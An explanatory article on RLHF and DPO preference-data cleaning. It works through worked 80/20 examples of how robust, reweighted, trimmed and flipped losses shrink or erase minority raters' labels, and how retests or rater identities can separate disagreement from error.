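# Whether quality-based reweighting of preference data silences minority values

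## Preference data, weights and minority views

Preference data are records of people choosing between answers that an AI model has written. Developers use them to train language models to give the kind of answer people chose, a practice known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the one a rater preferred.

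Many training recipes remove, reverse or give less weight to labels that look like mistakes. Quality-based reweighting means giving pairs or raters unequal weight according to some sign of quality, usually how far a label departs from other raters' choices or from a model's predictions. A rater with an unusual view departs from both without having made any mistake. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), which draws on a large literature about data annotation, makes this criticism of majority voting and the standard agreement scores. Both treat disagreement as noise, and removing the raters who diverge can be enough to give a dataset high agreement.

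### From a choice to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test to work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 pairs. Over 96% of the data was in English.

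Outside vendors now collect much of the preference data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical contract as about six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the buyer expecting to discard more of the early batches for low quality. Raters often mark on a scale how strongly they prefer one answer to another, but developers usually keep only which answer was preferred. That answer may still be incorrect, because the rater only has to judge it better than the other one.

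A reward model learns from these pairs to give every answer a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the loss, which for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. The reward gap is the score of the answer marked as preferred minus the score of the other. A large positive gap gives a loss near zero, a gap of zero gives a loss of 0.69, and a negative gap means the model and the rater rank the two answers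 in opposite orders.

The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. The strength of that penalty is a number called β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The best solution to the penalized problem multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e raised to the power r/β. Turned around, this means that the language model's own probabilities already imply a score:

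s(A) = β × ln(π(A) / π₀(A))

Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training writes A, and π₀(A) is the same probability for the frozen starting copy. The score also has a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out when we subtract one answer's score from another's. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, puts these implied scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimizes the same loss, −ln σ(s(preferred) − s(other)), so reward gap and loss mean the same thing in both methods.

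### Why developers distrust labels, and what they do

Raters often disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. In an earlier project on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the figure was 72%, and the researchers themselves agreed only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from oversights that people can correct through discussion, though they can also be talked out of a sound view.

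People also contradict themselves. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers by people from many countries, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). Spam is also common enough on crowdsourcing sites that researchers need reliable ways to filter it, according to *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025).

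Reward models give another reason for distrust. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten of them on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and averaged the reward gap for each pair. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average gap, even though the models had trained on those labels. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign of possible mislabeling and checked it against OpenAI's GPT-4. On held-out data, GPT-4 agreed with the human label in only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, against 96% of the 500 with the highest. However, GPT-4 may share the reward models' leaning towards the common view, so its agreement with them is better evidence that the labels are unusual than that they are wrong.

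A pair from the same dataset shows what developers can do with a doubtful label. A user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other recommendations. One answer keeps talking about board games, the other suggests new activities, and the rater chose the first. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, cite this as a clear case of mislabeling. Suppose a reward model scores the rejected answer 1.39 higher. The reward gap, chosen minus rejected, is then −1.39, and the label has a probability of 0.2.

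| Treatment | What enters training | Loss it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The label as given, weight 1 | 1.61 |
| Downweight | The label as given, weight 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Remove | Nothing, weight 0 | 0 |
| Flip | The opposite label, weight 1 | 0.22 |

Flipping a label goes further than removing it, because it counts the rater's vote for the other side. Both are common. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods, several of which can either remove or flip labels. One method treats a fixed share of the data, between 10% and 40%, as mislabeled, choosing the comparisons with the smallest reward gaps. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summary comparisons. It then used the result as the ground truth for all its experiments, so a model that matched the raters' original choices on the flipped comparisons would have been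 marked wrong.

Yeh and Li define a low-quality label as one that puts y₁ ahead "when y₂ is better than y₁", which assumes that one of the two answers is better for everyone.

### Where a dissenting label comes from

A dissenting label is one that goes against what most raters, or the current model, prefer. It can be an error that the rater would withdraw on reflection, a personal taste, such as a liking for short answers, or a value that the rater shares with a group, such as a conviction about when a model ought to refuse a request. Dropping errors silences no one, and dropping personal tastes loses a little information about how much people vary. But dropping labels that express a shared value removes the same view from the data whenever members of the group rate a prompt related to it.

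Errors seem to account for the smaller part of the disagreement between raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several raters per pair. Raters disagreed, beyond ties and slight leanings, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Errors in the answers, which raters can miss or judge differently, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Differences over length played a part in 38% and 44%, respectively. Disputes over how to word a refusal played a part in 20% of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 cases. Yeh and colleagues read low-agreement pairs from HH-RLHF in a similar way and attributed 28% to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37%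 to different thresholds for the same criterion.

These shares rest on researchers' guesses about other people's reasons, which are hard to guess even in cases that seem easy. In the board-game pair, the user asked, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" A rater could reasonably take that to mean other board games.

Neither study measured how much of the disagreement reflects differences between groups. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates random from systematic variation, and variation between individuals from variation between groups. Telling these apart requires repeated labels from identifiable raters, because a shared value appears as the same people dissenting in the same direction on many prompts, which a single label cannot show. *CleanRM* (2026) treats different sources of disagreement alike. Its examples include a plain failure to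 follow instructions and a pair on which raters who value emotional support may choose differently, and it treats disagreement in both cases as deviation from one "true preference".

Ghafouri and colleagues add the complication that some labels reflect no view. They examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes, answers that people give because the task requires one. For the question of minority values, non-attitudes can be grouped with errors, because discarding them removes none of the rater's views.

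Minority annotators are raters who share a view that most of the rater pool does not hold. They need not be a demographic minority, since a view common among the public can be rare in a pool of 40 contractors. Rare contexts, by contrast, are prompts, languages or situations that are scarce in the data and may call for a different answer. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to protect whichever group fares worst. The method allows for both cases, because its groups can be people with different preferences over the same prompts, or separate topics and tasks whose prompts do not overlap.

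A minority's labels can have high loss because the data is scarce or because groups disagree, and the two problems need different remedies. For example, raters of a seldom-used language may all prefer a formal reply where English speakers prefer a casual one. A model that has seen few prompts in that language will apply the English preference to them, and the labels will have high loss until it learns otherwise. More data from that language would fix this. It would not resolve a dispute between two groups over the same prompt, because collecting more labels would add to the majority's as well as the minority's.

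### Outvoted and downweighted

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers, 80 prefer A, 20 prefer B, and every label has weight 1. A pooled fit, which gives each answer a single score for all raters, has the lowest total loss when it gives A a 0.8 probability of being preferred. A's score is then higher than B's by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The reward gap is the score of the answer the rater preferred minus the score of the other answer. Each majority label therefore has a gap of 1.39 and a loss of 0.22, while each minority label has a gap of −1.39 and a loss of 1.61.

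The fit settles there because each label pulls on the scores with a strength equal to the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. The 80 majority labels pull with 0.2 each and the 20 minority labels with 0.8 each, so the total is 16 on either side. In ordinary training, the labels that fit worst pull hardest, and the scores end up reflecting the split among the raters exactly.

Even with equal weights, the minority is outvoted at the next step, when the language model has to answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat the pooled fit as a voting rule for this reason, and warn that training against the scores can magnify a small lead. Under the formula behind DPO, if the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the odds of A against B after ideal training are e^(1.39/β). With β at 1 the odds are 4 to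 1, which matches the raters. With β at 0.1 they are about a million to 1. With no penalty at all, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out, the model gives the majority's answer every time.

Downweighting a minority's labels reduces its influence further, beyond the effect of being outvoted. Suppose a quality rule cuts the weight of each of the 20 minority labels to 0.25. They now count as 5 against 80, so the fitted probability of A rises to 80/85, or 0.94, and its score lead doubles to 2.77. Retained weight measures this second loss as a group's share of the total training weight divided by its share of the labels, here (5/85) / (20/100) = 0.29. A value of 1 means the rule left the group's influence unchanged, and a lower value means the group was downweighted. Halving the weight of all 100 labels would keep the minority's retained weight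 at 1, and the minority would still be outvoted by the same ratio.

A flipped label should count as zero for the group that gave it. Even then, retained weight understates the damage, because flipping also adds a label to the majority. If there are 80 majority labels and 20 minority labels, removing ten of the minority labels leaves 80 against 10, while flipping them leaves 90 against 10. Averages over a whole dataset can also mislead. If a group supplies 20 of every 100 labels and dissents on only two of them, a filter that removes those two leaves the group with a retained weight of 0.92 but none of its dissenting labels. The measure is most informative when it covers only the prompts on which the group and the majority differ.

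Retained weight also does not show what users will get, so a full answer must look at how the trained model behaves. In the example above, a retained weight of 0.29 cuts B's share of the model's answers from 20% to 6% when β is 1. When β is 0.1, B had almost disappeared before the reweighting, so no user would notice the change. Real reward models can also depart from the 80/20 fit, because they must score many prompts with one set of parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models gave similar leads on disputed pairs and on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority vote.

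## How loss-based weights treat a dissenting label

Ordinary DPO already gives the most influence to the labels that the model fits worst. In the example of 100 raters, 80 for A and 20 for B, this extra influence lets the 20 labels counterbalance the 80. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, regard it as a fault because it amplifies the damage from wrong labels. Most rules for noisy preference data weaken or cancel this extra influence, even for dissenting labels that are not mistakes.

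### One flip rate for every pair

The simplest model of noise assumes that raters agree on the true preference and that a fixed share of labels, ε, are reversed at random. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives what ordinary training does with such data. If A is certainly the right answer and 20% of the labels are reversed, the fitted probability that A is preferred is 80%. It is also 80% if nobody makes a mistake and 20 raters in 100 really prefer B. A rule based on a flip rate assumes that the dissenting labels are errors, but distinguishing errors from real disagreement requires evidence from outside this one comparison.

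Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two rules of this kind. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, counts every label partly as its opposite. Robust DPO, their own method, subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) × loss(label) + ε × loss(opposite label)

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

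With ε at 0.2, conservative DPO counts each vote as 0.8 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the other. A gets 80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 68 and B gets 32, so the fit moves towards an even split. Robust DPO subtracts the 0.2 instead of adding it, which gives A 80 × 0.8 − 20 × 0.2 = 60 and B 20 × 0.8 − 80 × 0.2 = 0. With no weight on B, the fitted probability of A moves towards 100%. In general, robust DPO turns a minority share of q into (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the assumed flip rate. At ε = 0.2, a 30% minority shrinks to 17%, and a minority of 20% or less loses all its weight.

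Robust DPO and conservative DPO cannot single out a dissenter, because ε is the same for every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO adds the same constant, ε / (1 − 2ε), to every label's pull, and that conservative DPO subtracts ε from it. Retained weight therefore stays at 1. Robust DPO can still erase the group's view, because it treats a certain amount of dissent as error, whatever its source.

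Robust DPO's correction works when the label noise is random. Chowdhury and colleagues built pairs of film reviews, used a sentiment classifier to decide which was better, and then reversed 40% of the labels at random, so none of the reversed labels came from a person who preferred the negative review. After 1,000 training steps, the average score out of 1 was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO.

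### Weights that fall as the loss rises

Dr. DPO, short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO", gives each pair its own weight. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, define it as

weight = exp(−loss/β′) / average of exp(−loss/β′)

where β′ controls how steeply the weight falls and has a default value of 1. Since exp(−loss) is the label's probability, the default setting weights each label by how likely the model already finds it.

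This weighting exactly cancels the extra pull that DPO gives to dissenting labels. At the 80/20 fit, a majority label has a weight of 0.8 and a DPO pull of 0.2, and a minority label has a weight of 0.2 and a DPO pull of 0.8, so each label's weighted pull is 0.16. The majority's total pull is now 80 × 0.16 = 12.8 and the minority's is 20 × 0.16 = 3.2, so A's score keeps rising.

To see how far it rises, suppose a developer fits the scores, computes weights of exp(−loss/t), refits with those weights, and repeats. A majority label outweighs a minority label by the current odds for A raised to the power 1/t. There are four times as many majority labels, so each refit gives

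new odds = 4 × (old odds)^(1/t)

At t = 1, the odds for A rise from 4 to 16, 64 and then 256. At t = 2, they rise more slowly and settle at 16, because 4 × √16 = 16.

| Fit | Minority's share of the weight, t = 1 | Minority's share of the weight, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 20% |
| First refit | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Second refit | 1.5% | 8.1% |
| Third refit | 0.4% | 6.9% |
| Limit | 0% | 5.9% |

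At t = 2, the retained weight converges to 0.29. A higher t does less harm (at t = 5 the minority keeps 15%), while any t of 1 or below drives the minority's share to zero. Even a 40% minority holds only 1.7% of the weight after nine refits at t = 1.

Dr. DPO updates its weights continuously instead of refitting from scratch, but it has the same end point. With β′ at 1, its loss in this example is −ln(0.2 + 0.6p), where p is the probability of A, and the loss is lowest at p = 1. This pushes the model toward A, but a real model may never reach p = 1, because training usually stops long before that and prompts that share parameters limit each other's scores.

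Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on HH-RLHF with up to 40% of the labels reversed at random. With 40% reversed, the trained model ranked the preferred answer first in 58.8% of test pairs, compared with 55.2% for DPO. With no labels reversed, the figures were 66.2% and 63.6%, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the original data contains label noise. That is plausible, but this measure could not have revealed a loss of minority views, because it counts only which answer scores higher. In the running example, ranking A first agrees with 80 of the 100 raters whether the model gives A a probability of 80% or 99.6%.

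### Estimating a weight for each comparison

Dr. DPO has a fixed formula for the weight. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate the weights alongside the model. Each comparison has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the chance of seeing the label that the rater gave is

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

where p is the label's probability under the current scores. At w = 1 the pair trains as in DPO. At w = ½ it has no effect, below ½ it pushes the model the other way, and at w = 0 it counts as a full vote for the answer the rater rejected.

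A label keeps a weight of exactly 1 if the model agrees with it, or if the model contradicts it with only a small negative reward gap. Past a cut-off, the weight falls as the contradiction grows. A penalty discourages low weights, but it levels off, so under some settings the weight of a strongly contradicted label drops to 0.

The cut-off is a multiple of the spread of gaps across the whole dataset. Suppose that spread is 1 and the cut-off is 0.85, the value Luo and colleagues used for their language model. The minority labels, with a gap of −1.39, are past the cut-off, and the first update gives them a weight of 0.76. Each label's pull falls by more than that weight suggests, from 0.8 to 0.25. The 20 minority labels now have a total pull of about 5, against 16 for the majority.

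Luo and colleagues scaled the gaps for a practical reason. Gaps widen as a model trains, and downweighting widens them further at the next refit, through the same feedback as in the t = 1 calculation. A fixed cut-off on raw gaps would therefore flag a growing share of the data. Scaling limits the number of flags but does not stop dissenting labels from being flagged.

The proof that the method finds reversed labels requires the first fit to point roughly in the right direction. This usually holds when labels are reversed at random, but the proof can fail when a minority of labels is reversed in a way that depends on the features of the pair. Dissent over a shared value is closer to the second case, since members of a group dissent on particular kinds of prompt. In simulations, the error in the direction of the fitted preference was 0.38 with random reversals and 0.57 when the reversals depended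 on an unrelated feature. Ordinary DPO did slightly worse in both cases, so the main difficulty was the pattern of the labels.

The language-model test used 19,852 comparisons, with 10% to 30% of the labels reversed at random. A separate reward model scored the answers, and the model trained with the method won 53% to 55% of the time against a DPO model trained on the original labels. However, the method flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the untouched ones. At most half of the flagged labels were ones the researchers had reversed. Some of the untouched labels may already have been errors, but the win rate doesn't show how many were, or who gave them.

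Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, start from a different assumption, that behind all the labels lies one collective preference, which each rater reports correctly with probability η. The weight is the probability that a label is correct, given the model's current view:

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

The loss then counts the label with weight w and its opposite with weight 1 − w. If η is 0.9, each majority label in the example has a weight of 0.97 and each minority label 0.69. Once the model gives a label a probability below 10%, the loss weights the opposite label more than the one the rater chose.

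The method also re-estimates η as the average weight of the rater's labels. If the 100 labels were the whole dataset and came from a single source, alternating between the two steps would converge with A at about 85%. This result depends on the starting value of η, because several explanations fit the data equally well. For example, an 80/20 split could come from perfectly reliable raters, 80% of whom prefer A, or from raters who are 80% reliable and all prefer A.

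Estimating a separate reliability for each rater can make matters worse for someone who often dissents. If a rater sides with the 20% on every prompt and the model is held at 80/20, the rater's estimated reliability falls from 90% to 69%, then 36%, then 12%. At 12%, the method counts nearly all of that person's labels as votes for the other side. Someone who dissents on one prompt in ten would barely be affected. Cao and colleagues did not encounter this problem in their main experiments, where the datasets did not identify raters and they treated all labels as coming from one virtual annotator. They state their assumption openly, writing that for an algorithm that looks for a single preference, structured disagreements are "functionally equivalent to noise".

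*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual tokens, the word fragments that make up an answer, so that one bad passage does not count against the whole reply. In the paper's theory, a token gets less weight the more likely the label is to be reversed and the larger the update the token would cause. Weighting by token can preserve useful parts of an answer, but it does not protect a dissenting rater whose label the method treats as probably reversed.

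### Trimming and flipping by reward gap

Instead of weighting labels gradually, many cleaning rules drop those with the lowest reward gaps, which are also those with the highest loss. In the running example, dropping the worst-fitting fifth removes all 20 minority labels and leaves the 80 for A. Flipping those 20 labels instead gives A all 100.

Dropping the highest-loss labels across a whole dataset removes the smallest minorities first. Suppose 100 raters answer each of three questions and split 95 to 5, 80 to 20 and 60 to 40. In a model fitted to the pooled labels, the dissenting labels have losses of 3.00, 1.61 and 0.92. A developer who drops the fifth of the 300 labels with the highest losses removes all five dissenters on the first question, all 20 on the second and 35 of the 40 on the third. The developer keeps the label of a rater who meant to choose the minority answer but clicked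 the majority one by accident, because that label has a low loss.

Liang and colleagues combine trimming with a modified DPO loss. They add a second term, 1 minus the label's probability, and weight it 14 times as heavily as the DPO term in their main experiments. They prove that the second term alone would give the majority's answer a probability of 100%. When 80% of labels favor one answer, DPO alone gives that answer a probability of 80%, and the combined loss raises it to about 98% before any trimming. They keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities "could potentially avoid discrimination against minorities". Their method then drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, which in this example is the entire minority.

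The method also adds new pairs to replace those it trims. The paper gives the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which might be dropped because its label was wrong. For each dropped pair, the model writes new answers to the prompt. The method pairs these with the two original answers, marks the original as preferred each time, and adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the data. This keeps the prompt, which could help with rare contexts, but it discards the rater's choice between the two original answers, so it does little for minority annotators.

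### "Distributionally robust" methods with opposite signs

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) normally means training for the worst case over a set of reweighted versions of the data. For a given model, the worst case puts extra weight on the labels with the highest loss. Wu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as DRO, but its formula does the reverse. They define DRO using the maximum average loss over these reweightings, then write Dr. DPO's objective using the maximum average log-probability. Log-probability is minus the loss, so the second maximum selects the reweighting that gives the current model the lowest average loss.

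Wu and colleagues give a small example in which two pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0. With β′ at 0.1, Dr. DPO gives them weights of about 2.0 and 0.0. Wu and colleagues say this qualifies as a worst-case distribution, but a true worst case would give more weight to the pair with the loss of 1.0.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss the opposite sign. In KLDPO, one of its two methods, the weight is proportional to exp((loss − average loss)/τ), so it rises with the loss. The difference is easy to miss because the two approaches share vocabulary. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as an extension of the earlier approach, although KLDPO raises the weight of a dissenting label and the earlier approach lowers it.

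Reversing the sign in the running example changes the update to

new odds = 4 / (old odds)^(1/t)

At t = 1 the weights balance when the odds for A are 2, which gives the minority one third of the weight. Gradual updates reach that point, but with full refits the minority's share jumps back and forth between 20% and 50%. A smaller t moves the balance point closer to an even split. At t = 0.1, a value that Xu and colleagues used, the minority's share is 47%. It never settles above one half, because the majority's labels would then have the higher loss and start to gain weight.

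Weights that rise with the loss also give mistakes more weight. If the 20 labels for B were all mistakes, they would still get a third of the weight at t = 1. Developers who expect many errors therefore have a reason to want weights that fall with the loss, while those who expect users to differ from the raters have a reason to want weights that rise with it. Xu and colleagues were concerned with users who differ from the raters. In one test, they trained models on preferences that mostly favored text expressing fear, then evaluated them as the target shifted towards anger. DPO's performance fell sharply, while KLDPO's stayed steady. A classifier generated those preferences, so the test involved no disagreement between people.

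Kim and colleagues' method, DPO-PRO, keeps the prompts and answers fixed and applies the worst case only to the split between raters. If a share q of the raters prefer the answer that the model ranks lower, the method raises q by √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets the strength. With ρ at 0.1, B's share rises from 20% to 33%. However, q has to come from several raters or from a model's estimate, because with a single yes-or-no label per pair, q is 0 or 1, the adjustment is zero, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO.

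*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to rankings of several answers. Its loss adds a penalty based on the ranking that is least likely under the current model, which is the reverse of the model's own ranking. This penalty also works against the majority's lead. But the reversed ranking is a mathematical construction, and a minority group may rank the answers quite differently.

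The table below applies the main rules to the 80/20 example. The middle column gives the ratio of a minority label's weight to a majority label's weight at the equal-weight fit. This ratio excludes the weighting built into DPO's own loss.

| Rule | Relative weight of a minority label | Where B's probability settles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 20% |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 32% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
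| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.5 | 5.9% |
| Latent Collective Preference Optimization, η starting at 0.9 | 0.71 | 15% |
| Dropping the worst-fitting fifth | 0 | 0% |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 4 | 33% |

A reweighting rule can single out dissenters only if each label's weight depends on that label's own loss or gap. Published descriptions of which rules do this are unreliable. For example, Luo and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the methods that treat every comparison alike, but it gives each pair its own weight, as Zhu and colleagues correctly report.

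### When the weights are computed

A loss-based weight depends on how far training has gone. When DPO begins, the model is identical to its starting copy, so every label has a reward gap of 0 and the same loss, 0.69. Dissenting labels get a high loss only as the model learns what most raters prefer.

Models tend to learn common patterns first, so labels from rare contexts are especially at risk early in training. In the earlier example, raters in one language prefer a formal reply where English speakers prefer a casual one. Suppose their language supplies two of every 100 pairs and English the other 98. A simple model might have one score for casual replies in every language and a separate correction for the rare language. At the first step, the English labels push the shared score up by 98 × 0.5 = 49 and the rare labels push it down by 2 × 0.5 = 1, for a net increase of 48. The correction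 moves by only 1, so the loss on the rare labels rises before it falls. A developer who filters during the rise removes the labels from which the model would have learned the correction.

Waiting longer helps in that case, but not when groups disagree about the same prompt. In the running example, the loss on the minority's labels under a pooled fit stays at 1.61 no matter how long training lasts.

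Waiting also has a limit, because a large model can eventually memorize individual labels, including mistaken ones. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites a 2020 proof that stopping training early makes large neural networks robust to label noise. Liang and colleagues saw signs of memorization when they trained a model with DPO on summary comparisons that included reversed labels. The losses on reversed and untouched labels were similar and grew closer during training. Only about 34% of the pairs in the top fifth by DPO loss had reversed labels, compared with 60% when they used their own loss function.

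Luo and colleagues found the opposite trend. After one pass through the data, 17% to 42% of the labels their method flagged were truly reversed, depending on the settings. After a second pass, the range rose to 24% to 50%. This may be because downweighting a suspect label also makes the model slower to memorize it. The two teams used different models, data and losses, so their results do not establish one best time to filter.

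## When the data can tell disagreement from error

In the most common kind of preference data, with one anonymous label per comparison, no method can tell a mistake from a different view.

### Two populations that produce the same labels

If everyone prefers A but 20% of labels are random errors, the labels split 80/20, just as they would if nobody erred and 20% of people preferred B. When every comparison goes to a new, anonymous rater, the labels are independent, and a set of n labels in which k favor B has the same probability in both populations, 0.8^(n−k) × 0.2^k, so a developer who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely should still think so after a million labels.

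Varying the prompts does not help if the minority's view is the exact opposite of the majority's. Let d be the majority's score for A minus its score for B, which changes from prompt to prompt, and let the minority's difference be −d. The chance of a label for A is then

0.8 × σ(d) + 0.2 × σ(−d)

The formula for the labels is the same whether 20% of annotators hold scores exactly opposite to the majority's or everyone shares the majority's scores and a random 20% of labels are reversed. Other minority views can leave traces, such as dissent that clusters on certain prompts. Those traces count as evidence of disagreement only if the developer assumes that mistakes are equally common on every prompt, but people make more mistakes on hard prompts.

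A weighting rule computes its weights from the dataset, and the two populations, one with mistaken raters and one with a dissenting minority, are equally likely to produce any given dataset. A rule that downweights the mistakes in the first population must therefore downweight the minority in the second by just as much. Developers can still have good reasons to treat dissent as error, such as knowing that the raters were careless, but those reasons come from outside the labels.

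Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a more general version that includes raters who have no preference but must pick an answer. They count a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1, and define persistent disagreement as the variance between raters' average labels. If 80% of labels favor A, persistent disagreement can be anything from 0 to 0.64, and up to 40% of the labels can be forced guesses. They prove that if two populations produce the same labels, every test for telling them apart is wrong at least half the time in one of the two. The limit also applies to methods such as distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores and can therefore record a split but not its cause.

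Anonymous labels also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose two groups of equal size together favor A over B in 60% of their labels. Each group might choose A 60% of the time, which makes the average score difference 0.41. Or one group might choose A 99% of the time and the other 21%, which makes it 1.64. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single model serves different groups best when it aims for their average score, which developers cannot work out without some information about the raters.

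### Data that break the tie

The simplest way to tell disagreement from error is to ask the same rater the same question twice. People who misclick at random will often contradict themselves, while people with a settled view will not. The table shows four populations that all produce 80% of labels for A.

| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Would choose "no preference" |
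|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, 20% random errors | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| 80% prefer A, 20% prefer B, no errors | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| 87.5% prefer A, 12.5% prefer B, 10% random errors | 32% | 18% | 0% |
| 60% prefer A, 40% have no preference and guess | 32% | 20% | 40% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the second column minus the third always equals half the persistent disagreement. Retests easily separate the top two populations but barely distinguish the bottom two. To tell those two apart, raters also need a "no preference" option.

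Getting an answer for each comparison this way takes a lot of data. The paper's guarantee requires about 1,700 retests and 6,800 ordinary labels to classify a single comparison with 95% confidence when the quantities lie at least 0.3 from the decision thresholds. That bound is conservative, and a few dozen retests per comparison were enough in the paper's simulations. Even so, a developer would usually have to combine data from many prompts of the same kind. The method also assumes that a rater's second answer does not depend on the first. Raters who remember what they clicked may repeat a mistake, which then looks like a settled view.

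A rater can also give stable answers because they misunderstand the criterion in the same way each time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater would pass every retest, so finding the problem would take interviews or a comparison of how different groups use the criterion. Rewording a question catches another kind of instability, in which the answer changes with the wording. One rater scored a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls at 100 out of 100 for harm, then scored a differently worded version at 0.

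Removing inconsistent raters can change the result as well as reduce noise. In the same harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the lost ratings may have been guesses and others weakly held views, but the retests alone are not enough to tell how many were of each kind.

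Knowing which rater gave each label helps even if raters aren't retested. Suppose five prompts raise the same question of value. If 20% of labels are random errors, about 0.03% of raters will dissent on all five, but if 20% of raters hold the opposite view, 20% will. According to Shirali and colleagues, even a little information about raters can improve results substantially. Reconstructing one person's preferences in full is much harder. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that the number of varied comparisons each person must answer grows with the number of parameters in the reward model.

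If the data includes each rater's group, such as country or age, analysts can check whether dissent is concentrated in one part of the pool. If a fifth of the raters come from one country and supply all the labels for B, random error is a very unlikely explanation. Dissent spread evenly across the recorded groups may still reflect a shared view, because people who agree about religion or politics may differ in age and nationality. Groups may also label differently because they interpret the instructions differently.

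Prompt context shows where dissent occurs. If nearly everyone who rates legal questions prefers the longer answer, while most raters elsewhere prefer the shorter one, the labels probably reflect a rule specific to legal questions. Context is less helpful when raters split 80/20 on a single prompt, because the prompt may be divisive or just difficult.

Another option is to ask people to pick the best of three answers instead of the better of two. Chidambaram and colleagues consider a population in which half the people have exactly opposite preferences to the other half. Every two-way comparison splits 50/50, as it would if everyone guessed. They show that three-way choices can reveal the division, even with one anonymous choice per person.

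For example, suppose half the raters score a strict answer 2, a moderate answer 0 and a lenient answer −2, and the other half do the reverse. Only 12% of raters will pick the moderate answer, compared with 33% if everyone guesses. The proof assumes that scores are a weighted sum of known features, that those features vary widely, and that people's preferences are unrelated to which prompts and answers they see.

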